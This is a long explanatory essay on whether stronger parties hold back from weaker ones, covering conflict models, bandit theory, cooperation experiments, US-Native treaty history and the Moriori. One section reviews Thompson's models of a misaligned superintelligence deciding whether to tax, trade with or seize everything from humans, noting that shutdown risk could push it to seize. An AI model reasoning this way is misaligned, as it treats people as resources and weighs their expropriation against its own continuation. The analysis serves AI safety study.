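Weaker sides often do better than a fixed chance of winning would suggest, because they can put more effort into the conflict. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer contenders have reason to fight harder and so often improve their position relative to richer ones.

In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts, F₁ and F₂, determine how they share it. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the formula for the first side's share:

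F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The number m measures how decisive superior effort is. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort gets twice the opponent's share if m is 1, and eight times the opponent's share if m is 3.

Suppose one side starts with 100 and the other with 50, m is 1, and the pool is the sum of what they produce. Each side's best choice is then to spend 37.5 on fighting, which is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources. They produce 75 between them and share it equally, although one started twice as rich. Both spend the same amount on fighting because moving a unit of effort there from production brings either side the same gain and the same loss.

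If the poorer side starts with only 10, it can't match the richer side's effort even by spending everything on fighting. The outcome then depends heavily on m:

| m | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 23 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 71 | 7 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 75 | 5 | 15 to 1 |

When m is 1, the poorer side more than doubles what it started with. When m is 3, the ratio stays close to the original ten to one, and when m is 4, it grows. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that the richer side increases its advantage only if conflict is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

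The paradox also depends on the two sides being about equally good at fighting. Lecture notes from Florida State University, *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, compare differences in wealth and skill when two nations fight over an outside resource and m is 1. Equally skilled nations can expect the same net gain, after subtracting the resources they use in fighting, as long as the poorer one's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize. Even a nation whose resources are worth 1 per cent of the prize can expect a net gain of 9 per cent of it, against 81 per cent for a rich opponent.

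Differences in skill have a much larger effect. If neither nation is short of resources and one fights λ times as effectively as the other, its net gain is λ² times as large. With a tenfold advantage in skill, it can expect about 83 per cent of the prize, while its opponent can expect less than 1 per cent. The less skilled side can't make up for this by trying harder, because extra effort brings it too little. A gap in skill can therefore remove the advantage that the paradox gives the poorer side when both are equally skilled.

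Other assumptions about fighting also change the result. When the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio, a side that deploys nothing still has some chance of winning. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, finds that such a contest can end in peace, submission, insurgency or war.

Hirshleifer's model also assumes that each side can fight for everything the other produces. If the richer side could protect its output completely, the poorer side would gain nothing by fighting harder for a share of it.

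## When the stronger party gains by leaving the weaker something

A side that loses almost nothing by fighting has little reason to offer good terms, but the bargaining models that lead to this conclusion mostly treat the prize as fixed. If the weaker side produces what the stronger side wants, taking everything today may leave less to take tomorrow. This gives the weaker side some protection even if it can't harm the stronger side. It may be able to move to a rival power, produce less when it keeps too little of its output, or refuse to produce until someone pays.

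### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of robber in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because another bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls one area and expects to stay there. He takes a regular share as tax and leaves the rest, because people who keep nothing have no reason to produce more than they need to survive. Olson said such a ruler has an encompassing interest, meaning that he gets part of everything his subjects make and so loses when they make less.

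Suppose that people produce 100 when nobody taxes them, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 50 per cent then brings the ruler 25, a tax of 80 per cent brings 16, and a tax of 100 per cent brings nothing. He does best at 50 per cent, which leaves his subjects with 25 instead of 100. They are better off than if he took everything, but he chooses the rate that brings him the most. He will hold to it only if he is patient and expects to stay in control, as Leeson notes in *Trading with Bandits* (2007). Otherwise he will take everything he can, like a roving bandit.

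### Caravans in west central Africa

Leeson himself studies a region where the strong did not rule the weak. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled into the interior of west central Africa to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European exporters on the coast. The middlemen controlled the supply of firearms to the interior, where most villages had no defences, so they could often take what they wanted by force. Villagers could refuse to deal with a caravan that had robbed them, but it could rob them again. Villagers also could not easily move away or catch thieves who fled to the coast.

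The villagers could, however, control how much there was to steal. Leeson argues that they kept their stocks low, leaving rubber in the forest where nobody could steal it, and traded on credit. The caravans paid in advance, mostly in goods that the villagers soon used up, such as alcohol and tobacco, and came back later for the ivory or rubber.

In Leeson's model, a caravan earns H by staying at home and E by trading. Because it pays now and receives the goods later, trade is worth only δE to it, where δ is its discount factor. It will pay in advance if δE is greater than H, or:

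δ > H/E

For example, if trade is worth 100 and staying at home is worth 60, δ must be above 0.6. The caravan gains less from robbing a village that has almost nothing stored than from staying at home. The villagers deliver what they owe because the caravan would otherwise seize whatever they have. When one chief could not repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats.

When villagers owed the caravans a debt, the caravans had a reason to keep them safe from other robbers, since a dead or ruined debtor could not deliver what he owed. Competition between caravans could also improve the villagers' terms. One traveller complained that people who traded constantly with the coast had so much cloth that they asked more than he could afford.

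Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they could not hide until someone paid. If robbing such a village yields W, which is greater than H, only caravans with a δ above W/E will trade. Leeson suggests that these villages covered their losses by charging peaceful caravans a tribute before trading. A caravan would pay up to δE − W. With E = 100 and W = 70, a caravan with a δ of 0.9 would pay up to 20, while one with a δ of 0.6 would rob the village.

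Credit gave little protection against caravans that wanted slaves, because the people they wanted were already there. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, and often mentioned it in the second half, after Angola had banned slave trading in 1836 and slavery in 1858. This fits the theory, but buyers often pay in advance for goods that take months to collect, even where nobody fears robbery, so the change in what caravans bought could by itself explain the growth of credit.

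### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies these ideas to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He works through four cases, starting with one in which people can still punish the AI.

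In this first case, the AI gains most by stealing without punishment, less by trading, and least by stealing and being caught. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by accepting it. If a theft loses them 10, they will punish it if doing so loses them 4, but not if it loses them 15. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI could then take a great deal in small amounts, unless people sometimes punished a theft to deter later ones, even when they lost more by punishing it than by accepting it.

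In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs are equally strong, and people can move part of their production to a rival's area. If the AI seizes everything instead of skimming off part, people leave for a rival that takes less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The AI can skim only as long as people lose less by staying than by leaving, so its rivals' terms and what people lose by moving limit how much it can take. This protection fails if the rivals agree not to compete, if none of them would take less, or if people's wealth is in something they can't move, such as land. Leeson similarly argues that boycotts work against a robber who stays in one place if his victims can leave.

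The third case is a monopolist with no rivals and subjects who can't leave. Here Thompson uses Olson's idea. The AI chooses between seizing everything at once and taxing people indefinitely, and its choice depends on four quantities:

- S is what it gets in the first period if it seizes everything.
- T is what it gets in each period if it taxes.
- s is what it gets in each later period if it has seized everything in the first.
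- δ is its discount factor.

Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Seizing is worth S at once and s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is therefore at least as good as seizing when:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

An equivalent form shows more clearly what the AI is comparing:

δ(T − s)/(1 − δ) ≥ S − T

The right side is the stronger party's immediate gain from seizing. The left side is the present value of the income it loses later, T − s in each period. The same condition applies in the second case, where T is the income from skimming and s is the income left after people have moved production to a rival.

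Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The AI will tax if its δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. With ten times as much to seize, S is 1,000 and δ must be at least 970/990, or about 0.98. So accumulated wealth puts people at greater risk unless it also raises the tax they can pay.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. But an agent that might lose its position has reason to discount the future. With S at 1,000, an AI that cared equally about every period would still seize everything if it had more than about a 2 per cent chance per period of being shut down or displaced by a rival.

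In the fourth case, which Thompson adapts from Leeson's model, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in what people produce later. If people build up a large stock of zinc, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them is not worthwhile, and the AI must either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc. It pays in advance if β ≥ I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring them, E is what it gets by trading, and β is its discount factor between paying and receiving the zinc.

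People do best in the fourth of Thompson's cases, where a patient AI pays them the full price, even though he describes their position as getting worse from each case to the next. They do better because he has changed the AI's payoffs. In the third case, the AI gains more from robbing people who are already at subsistence than from trade (s > E), so it never trades. In the fourth, it gains more from trade than from ignoring people, and more from ignoring them than from robbing them at subsistence (E > I > s). If the third case's ranking still held, the AI would rob them instead of paying.

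The threat to produce nothing also fails if the AI can force people to work. A caravan passing through a village could hardly have supervised months of rubber collecting, but a superintelligence that controlled a whole territory might be able to supervise its workers constantly.

### The assumption that taxing brings more than seizing

The monopolist holds back only if the tax, T, is greater than s, the income it would still have after seizing everything. As δ approaches 1, Thompson's condition approaches T ≥ s. If a stripped population, or the resources taken from it, would bring in as much as the tax did, the AI loses no later income by seizing everything now, and it will do so however patient it is.

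| S | T | s | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 30 | 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | none |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.98 |

Thompson gives two reasons why s would be low. People who have lost everything have less reason to work, and seizure may destroy labour and equipment. Both depend on the AI needing people to turn the resources into output. Suppose a mine produces 50 each period, and the miners keep 20 while the AI takes 30. If the AI could run the mine with machines that cost 5 a period, it would get 45 without the miners, a gain of 15 in every future period. A more patient AI would therefore have more reason to remove them.

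Thompson's reply uses comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task can gain by leaving some tasks to others. An AI that made zinc more efficiently than people might still leave the work to them because it had more valuable uses for its computing power. This reply is good if the AI is limited by its own computing power. But if it can easily build more machines, and the scarce resources are the land and energy that people use, the AI may do better without people. Thompson's model therefore can't show that people would be safe unless it is combined with an argument that they would still produce something the AI wanted.

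The tax must also cover the cost of collecting it. If guarding and administering the population takes half of a tax of 30, T is only 15, and the lowest δ in the first example rises from 0.78 to 0.94. In Powell's model of costly peace, a similar expense gives the stronger side a reason to fight.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, includes a model of an economy without production, where the total amount of resources is fixed and the strong can take from the weak. If an AI is stronger than every human and always wants more, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything. If it wants only a limited amount, people keep the rest. As Thompson explains, Gans still thinks an AI might hold back, because it would have to delegate acquiring resources to other AIs and might not be able to control them.

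### What kind of restraint this is

Even if T is greater than s, Thompson's monopolist takes what people produce and gives nothing back, so it does not respect their property. Its restraint is not a convention, because it doesn't depend on people holding back in return, nor an internalised norm, because it ends as soon as the monopolist would gain more by seizing. One possible outcome of a large power gap is therefore peace on much worse terms for the weak.

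Thompson says that the same reasoning applies to enslavement. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased what the owner could extract over time, so Thompson concludes that self-interest would protect enslaved people from "gratuitous cruelty". But cruelty that made people work harder would not be gratuitous. The owner would also have no direct reason to support people too old or ill to work, although neglecting them might make others less productive.

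Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for instance by capping its share, so that people would invest more. Rulers have sometimes done this. But nobody could enforce the cap against a monopolist, so the AI would keep to it only while it would lose more future output by breaking it than it would gain immediately. This is the same calculation by which it chose to tax.

### How much inequality cooperation tolerates

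Researchers have tested how well the threat to withhold work protects a weaker partner, though no experiment can put people at the mercy of a superintelligence. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which nobody can steal. In the two-player version, each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity, a number between 1 and 2, and divides the total equally. A player gets back less than one token for each token contributed, so each is tempted to contribute nothing, but every contribution raises their combined earnings. The only way to punish a partner is to stop contributing.

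Let e be the richer player's share of the two incomes, and suppose that both have productivity r. Contributing everything in every round can be an equilibrium only if:

δ × r/(2 − r) ≥ e/(1 − e)

The right side is the number of times richer one player is than the other. It has the same form as the stronger animal's odds of winning, x/(1 − x), in the theory of animal contests. If r is 1.6, r/(2 − r) is 4, so a player more than four times as rich as its partner will not contribute fully, even if it is extremely patient. Hauser and colleagues prove that for any level of productivity and any δ below 1, full cooperation fails once one player has almost all the income, because the poorer player then has too little to withhold.

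The limit also depends on who is more productive. If the richer player has a productivity of 1.9 and the poorer one 1.3, the limit for very patient players is 13 to one. The richer player loses little by cooperating, because it gets back 0.95 of each token it puts in. If the richer player is less productive, the limit is only about 2.7 to one.

The researchers recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. The δ values in the table follow from the researchers' condition for full cooperation, and the last column shows what the pairs actually contributed.

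| Incomes | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of income contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none | 45.5% |

Contributions were much lower in the two groups where, according to the theory, cooperation is hardest, but they did not fall to zero. In one of these groups, the richer player had no selfish reason to contribute everything, however patient they were. Cooperation still continued there on terms that favoured the rich, with the poorer players giving 62.9 per cent of their income and the richer ones 39.7 per cent. In about one round in eight, both gave 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's income and a third of the richer player's.

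The experiment supports the claim that a party with little to withhold gets less cooperation. But it can't show how people behave when they could seize everything, because the players could not take each other's income and the stakes were small, with an average bonus of $1.70. An earlier experiment by van Gerwen and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the more skilled or the less skilled members of a group received training. Hauser and colleagues think this may be because those groups played only six rounds and knew when the game would end.

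Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (2025) finds the same pattern when players belong to several overlapping groups. Equal incomes favour cooperation when everyone is equally productive, and unequal incomes favour it when they are not. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, compare the division of income that maximises output with the one that sustains cooperation at the lowest δ. Both give more to more productive players, but the first is always more unequal. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and a δ of 0.9, their formulas give a split of about 92–8 for the highest output and 69–31 for the most resilient cooperation. At 92–8, the richer player would stop cooperating if it became slightly less patient.

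## Treaties and conquest in colonial encounters

Europeans and Native American nations made agreements for more than two centuries. Over that time, the Europeans and their descendants went from being the weaker side in much of North America to being far stronger. The texts of many agreements survive, so researchers can study how the terms changed as power shifted. But the effect of power is hard to isolate, because disease, immigration and ideas about race were changing relations over the same years.

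### The middle ground

The French called the country around the Great Lakes the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country. From the seventeenth century, French traders, priests and soldiers lived there among Algonquian-speaking peoples who greatly outnumbered them. *The Middle Ground* (White 1991) describes the customs the two sides came to share between 1650 and 1815. Each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought were the other's values, and was often wrong about them. For example, they spoke of their alliance as a family, with the French as fathers and the Algonquians as children. The French thought a father gave orders, but the Algonquians expected him to give presents and settle quarrels, and the French had to give presents and settle quarrels to keep their allies.

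In a later preface, White lists the conditions that made this possible. A state was dealing with people who did not live under a state, power was roughly balanced, each side needed or wanted something the other had, and neither could gather enough force to make the other obey. *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?* (Deloria, 2006) quotes White's statement that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

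Deloria suggests that middle grounds turn into unequal relationships when power shifts decisively. This is partly true by definition, because White counts a rough balance of power among the conditions for a middle ground. The aftermath of Britain's conquest of French Canada in 1760 is more informative. Britain thought it had become dominant, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the customary presents. In 1763, a coalition whose best-known leader was the Odawa chief Pontiac captured eight British forts, and British officials returned to presents and negotiation. The nations could not have driven Britain out of North America, but they could make ignoring them more expensive than giving presents.

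A balance of power was not enough to keep the peace. White (2006), in *Creative Misunderstandings and New Understandings*, describes how a French officer, Bourgmont, tried to extend the alliance west of the Missouri River in the 1720s. He arranged a peace that included the Plains Apache and ended slave raiding in which Frenchmen took part. But the French had no missions, garrisons or licensed traders there to maintain it, and it collapsed after he went home. The Apache suffered the most. As in the trenches, restraint failed even though neither side had become much stronger.

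The National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground* dates the decline of the Great Lakes arrangement from 1815, when the war between Britain and the United States ended. The power gap then widened in several ways. The Native nations lost the prospect of British military help, and with it their main alternative to dealing with the Americans. According to the National Park Service's *Re-drawing the Line*, the Americans saw little need for Native allies once the British had gone, and farming was making Native trading partners less important. The non-Native population of the United States was also growing, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870.

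### Local consent in early European expansion

Like the French, other Europeans depended on local people. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no decisive military advantage over the larger powers of Asia and Africa until late in the eighteenth century. He disputes an older view, associated with the historian Geoffrey Parker, that guns, fortresses and disciplined infantry explain Europe's early conquests. Sharman points out that the Europeans who went overseas were usually few, often worked for trading companies, and rarely fought the way armies fought in Europe. They relied on local allies and commonly deferred to local rulers, many of whom cared about land and let the Europeans control sea trade.

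When Europeans overestimated their strength, they could lose badly. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686 and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a large fine. The Spanish won in Mexico with the help of tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

Only some local people consented, often in order to defeat others. The Tlaxcalans, for example, agreed to help Spain conquer the Aztecs. Arms also mattered more at sea and in defending coastal forts than in wars inland. Even so, if Sharman is broadly right, the many early treaties in which Europeans promised friendship and paid for what they took are weak evidence of restraint by the strong, because the Europeans who signed them were often the weaker party.

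The same was true for a time in North America. Calloway (1995), in *The American Revolution in Indian Country*, writes that the Native nations were still powerful in 1783, although American troops had burned many of their villages and crops. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Treaties*, the United States and Canada made their early treaties of peace and friendship with the nations because neither colonising power could defeat them.

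### Measuring how harsh the treaties were

To study the whole series of agreements for *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling collected about 600 documents from 1784 to 1911 and converted them into text that a computer could compare. The documents included agreements that Congress rejected, as well as later laws and presidential orders that transferred land.

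Spirling first measured how similar the documents were in their wording, then used principal components analysis, which finds the single scale along which a set of items differs most. The calculation only places the documents in order, so Spirling worked out what the order meant by looking at well-known treaties and at the words typical of each end. According to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022), words such as "friendship" and "peace" marked the conciliatory end, and "relinquish" and "reservation" the harsh end. Spirling could then see how the average agreement moved along the scale over time.

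In the 1820s, the United States began to demand much more from Native nations that were growing weaker. Spirling identifies this as the important shift in treaty terms in his own summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*. Historians had often treated 1871 as the turning point, when Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with Native nations and so gave the House of Representatives more say over later agreements. Spirling reports little sign that this changed the terms. He concludes that the details of institutions matter little to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

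The scale measures wording, which is only an indirect guide to how well each nation did. A treaty that ended a war would mention peace, and a treaty that sold land would mention relinquishing it, even if the price was fair. Some of the change in wording therefore reflects a change in the treaties' purpose. That change in purpose is still evidence about power, since a government that fears its neighbours has more reason to seek their friendship. The scale also can't show whether the United States kept its promises.

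The conclusion about institutions is also narrow. The 1871 reform changed which American politicians approved the terms but gave the nations no new way to enforce them. Carlos and colleagues add that the nations had already lost much of their bargaining power by the 1860s, and that this may be why Congress began to question the need for treaties. If so, the end of treaty-making resulted from the power gap and does not show how much an institution could have protected the nations while they were still strong.

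### Raid or trade

Even a treaty with worse terms is an alternative to war. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why the United States and the Native nations fought more as the century went on if both sides preferred a settlement. In their model, two groups with competing claims to land first decide whether to press their claims or give way. If neither gives way, they bargain over the land or fight for it, depending on what each expects to gain and lose by fighting.

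Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to the journalist John Tierney's summary of the counts, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. Battles increased especially fast after the army expanded during the Civil War of 1861–65, and treaties then stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the shift away from mostly peaceful dealings slightly earlier, to about 1830.

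The standing army, a permanent force of professional soldiers, is a large part of Anderson and McChesney's explanation. Earlier settlers who wanted land often had to fight for it themselves or serve in a local militia. A standing army let later settlers take land while taxpayers paid for the fighting and soldiers bore most of the danger.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to some settlers, its owners will sell it for 40, and taking it by force would cost 60. Settlers who pay for the fighting themselves gain 60 by buying and 40 by fighting, so they buy. If taxpayers cover 50 of the cost, the settlers gain 90 by fighting and will press the government to attack, even though the country as a whole would still do better to buy.

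The owners could avoid this attack by cutting their price to less than 10. As in the bargaining model, cheap fighting alone leads to lower prices, and war requires some further cause. Anderson and McChesney supply one in a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, where they write that a standing army creates "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". If an officer needs battles to win promotion, even an offer of all the land may not satisfy him.

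Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that settlers who intruded on Indian land would start a war costing other citizens a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought it would be cheaper, and more just, to send soldiers against the settlers. People who wanted to fight Native nations looked for others to share the cost. According to Ablavsky (2014), Georgia ratified the US Constitution to get federal help in its war with the Creeks.

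The link between the army and the rise in battles is less clear than this account suggests. Tierney dates the standing army from the war with Mexico in the 1840s, whereas the Independent Institute's essay puts the change from militias to regular soldiers in 1865. The idea of a standing army had won support long before either date. Windisch (2018) argues that a coalition of Native nations gave it a decisive push in the 1790s by defeating American forces in the Battle of a Thousand Slain. The nations' ability to do harm thus protected them in the short run but also gave the United States a reason to build a stronger army.

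Militias were not reliably peaceful either. In 1864, Colorado volunteers who had enlisted for 100 days attacked a peaceful Cheyenne camp flying an American flag at Sand Creek. An army inquiry condemned the massacre as cowardly slaughter, according to History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010). A captain who had ordered his company not to fire testified against the commander and was later shot dead in Denver.

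The counts also have gaps. The treaty count falls to zero after 1871 because Congress had abolished treaties, although the government kept making similar agreements under another name. Battles involving regular soldiers were more likely to leave official records than killings by settlers. Carlos and colleagues cite a study of army records that covers more than 1,800 violent incidents between 1830 and 1897, and note that some western states and territories also offered bounties for scalps.

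Even with these gaps, the rise in fighting is hard to reconcile with the simplest theories of unequal contests, in which the weaker side gives way once the difference in strength is obvious. The weaker side may fight anyway if it has little to lose, like an animal that will probably never breed if it retreats. The Santee Sioux of Minnesota were in this position in 1862. They had sold 24 million acres in 1851, but the government did not pay them as promised. When their crops failed, they were desperate for food and tried to take the land back by force. They lost within weeks. Military courts sentenced 303 men to death after trials lasting about ten minutes each, and the army hanged 38 of them.

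### Prices paid for land

The prices the United States paid for Indian land are a more direct measure of the terms than the wording of the treaties. Anderson and McChesney put the total paid by the twentieth century at about $800 million, so the government did not take all of it without payment. But it paid very little per acre. The average in the central and northern Great Plains was ten cents, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, and the price promised to the Santee works out to about six cents. From 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land.

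The comparison somewhat exaggerates the government's profit, because the government had to survey the land before selling it, and some land stayed unsold for decades. But the real payment was often lower than the stated one, because officials spent much of the money on programmes meant to turn Native people into Christian farmers, and supplied poor goods and services.

In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) developed a theory of how force affects negotiated prices and tested it on treaties between the United States and Native nations. Wood concluded that the US government used its superior military strength to pay less for land.

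Prices were also low because the Indian nations had only one legal buyer. An act of 1790 allowed land sales only through a treaty with the United States. In an 1823 dispute over a tract in Illinois, the Supreme Court ruled for a man who had bought it from the federal government over one who had bought it from Indian nations. A seller with only one possible buyer will get a low price even if nobody threatens violence. But the government needed power to exclude other buyers, and after 1815 no European empire nearby was likely to offer the nations better terms.

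In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The US Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without payment. Senator Weller of California told his colleagues that the reserved areas contained gold. Once it became profitable to dig there, he said, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

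### Other causes of the worsening terms

Weller's argument was convenient for a senator whose voters wanted the gold, but the government often did find it hard to control its citizens. A tribal nation might sign a treaty with Washington and then face a state, a militia or a crowd of settlers who ignored it. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how Kentucky militiamen murdered a Shawnee chief who was carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that guaranteed his people's rights. An 1807 law let the government use soldiers to remove squatters, who had occupied land illegally. The government rarely did so, and as squatters gained votes, Congress began to give them the first right to buy the land they occupied.

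Treaty promises could fail even when the officials who made them were sincere, which makes this an unusual commitment problem. The Cherokee took their case against Georgia to the Supreme Court, which held in 1832 that the state's laws had no force in their territory. Three years later, a group of Cherokee without authority from their nation signed a treaty that gave up its land in the east. The federal government said that it could not protect the Cherokee from Georgia, and the army then marched them to what is now Oklahoma, a removal in which thousands died. The Court had ruled in the Cherokee's favour, but nobody with enough power to enforce the ruling was willing to do so.

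Demand for land also mattered, separately from military strength. For 1,855 areas that are now US counties, Carlos and colleagues compared settler numbers with the dates when Native nations gave up the land. Among counties with similar numbers of settlers, nations were more likely to give up land where a neighbouring county had more settlers. This does not by itself separate demand from strength, since a larger settler population both wants more land and can raise more soldiers.

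The nations of Michigan, like the Cherokee, faced pressure to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of their roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850, they had given up most of their territory, but about 6,000 people were living on reservations or on land they had bought with money from earlier sales. The United States was far stronger than both the Michigan nations and the Cherokee. Carlos and colleagues think the outcomes probably differed because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than land in Georgia, where the Cherokee had productive farms and prospectors had found gold. In Michigan, a large difference in power did not lead to the nations' removal when the stronger side had less to gain from it.

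European diseases killed a large part of the Native population, in many places before any settlers arrived. Deaths from an epidemic do not show that anyone broke a rule, so the fall in population can't be used to measure violence. But epidemics also contributed to the power gap by killing fighters and breaking up communities, which made the nations easier to attack.

Many Americans also held racial ideas that excluded Native people from the protection of ordinary agreements. General John Pope, who commanded the campaign against the Santee, said that they were by no means people "with whom treaties or compromises can be made". But such beliefs do not seem to have been the main cause of conquest, because officials who held Native people in contempt could still show restraint when they had reason to fear an Indian war. In 1816, when the government still had such reason, the secretary of war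 told his commanders that intruding on the land of friendly tribes was illegal and against policy, though he called the tribes the government's "savage neighbors" in the same order. Contempt probably did more harm later, when the government had fewer other reasons for restraint.

These causes are hard to isolate because several reached a turning point within about fifteen years. By 1830, British support had ended, the settler population had grown, the Supreme Court had weakened Native land rights, and Congress had passed a law to remove Native nations to the west. The timing of the shift Spirling found fits an explanation based on power, but would also fit one based mainly on the demand for land.

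### The Moriori and Nunuku's Law

In North America, the weaker side could and often did fight back, but the Moriori, the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, about 770 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand, had decided not to. Their history bears on the separate question of whether one side's restraint influences outsiders who never shared the rule.

The Moriori are a Polynesian people related to the Māori of mainland New Zealand. In their tradition, an early chief named Nunuku ended a period of fighting between tribes by forbidding killing, and cursed anyone who disobeyed: "May your bowels rot the day you disobey". The date of this law is uncertain. Davis and Solomon, in the official online encyclopedia of New Zealand, write that the Moriori lived peacefully for 600 years afterwards, but also that current research dates their arrival to about 1500. In that case the law would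 have been at most about 335 years old in 1835. Either way, nine tribes had kept it for many generations. It worked as a convention among them because each tribe could expect the others to keep it, but they also held it sacred.

The Moriori had already applied the law to strangers. In 1791, sailors from a British ship shot a Moriori man in a dispute over a fishing net. The elders decided that their own people were partly to blame, and planned to greet the next visitors peacefully. The next visitors were mostly seal hunters, who brought diseases that reduced the Moriori population from about 2,000 to under 1,700.

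In 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, came to settle in the Chatham Islands. Neighbours with muskets had earlier pushed them out of their homeland. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, they had heard that the islands had plenty of food and people who would not fight. One Māori visitor later recalled telling them that the inhabitants had no weapons and "do not understand how to fight". His recollection was not published until 1892, but it suggests that the law's reputation helped to attract the invaders.

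They seized a trading ship and crossed in two voyages. The first brought about 470 people, most of them sick when they landed, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The second brought the rest about eighteen days later.

When the newcomers' intentions became clear, the Moriori held a council. Davis and Solomon report that 1,000 men attended. The younger men wanted to fight, arguing that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that the law was a covenant with their gods, and the council upheld it. The law was an internalised norm in their dealings with the newcomers, because the Moriori had no reason to expect restraint in return.

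The newcomers followed their own custom of claiming land by walking over it and killing some of the people living there. Te Ara puts the number killed at over 200, and Davis and Solomon put it at about 300. The invaders enslaved the other Moriori, who killed no Māori. Lists made by Moriori elders record 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. The causes included later killings, introduced diseases and what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. By 1862, only 101 Moriori were left.

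The Moriori were not clearly the weaker side at first. They had more people, and for eighteen days they faced only the first shipload of invaders. Nobody can know whether they would have won a fight, because the invaders had guns and recent experience of war. But part of the power gap came from the Moriori's own law against killing, which removed the risk that even weak defenders normally pose to an attacker. The two sides had never shared a rule of restraint, so the invaders did not drop one when they became strong. The case therefore shows that one side's restraint does not create a shared rule, but it can't show that unequal power destroys one.

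Britain later had the chance to enforce the Moriori's claims. It took control of New Zealand in 1840, but its officials did not formally free the Moriori until 1863. In 1870, a government land court awarded 97.3 per cent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, though almost all the Māori had left by then. The court gave most weight to who had occupied the land in 1840, five years after the invasion, and none to the Moriori's long occupation before that.

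Many New Zealanders came to believe, wrongly, that the Moriori had been a separate race and had died out. Moriori descendants began a cultural revival in the 1980s, and in 2020 they reached a settlement with the government that included an apology, the return of some land and a payment of $18 million.

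## Restraint toward those who cannot retaliate

In 2020 the New Zealand government agreed to apologise to the Moriori and return land, although the Moriori could not have forced it to do either. Strong parties sometimes treat people well who cannot hurt them. It is hard to tell why, because sparing the weak may still serve the strong party's own interests in some less obvious way.

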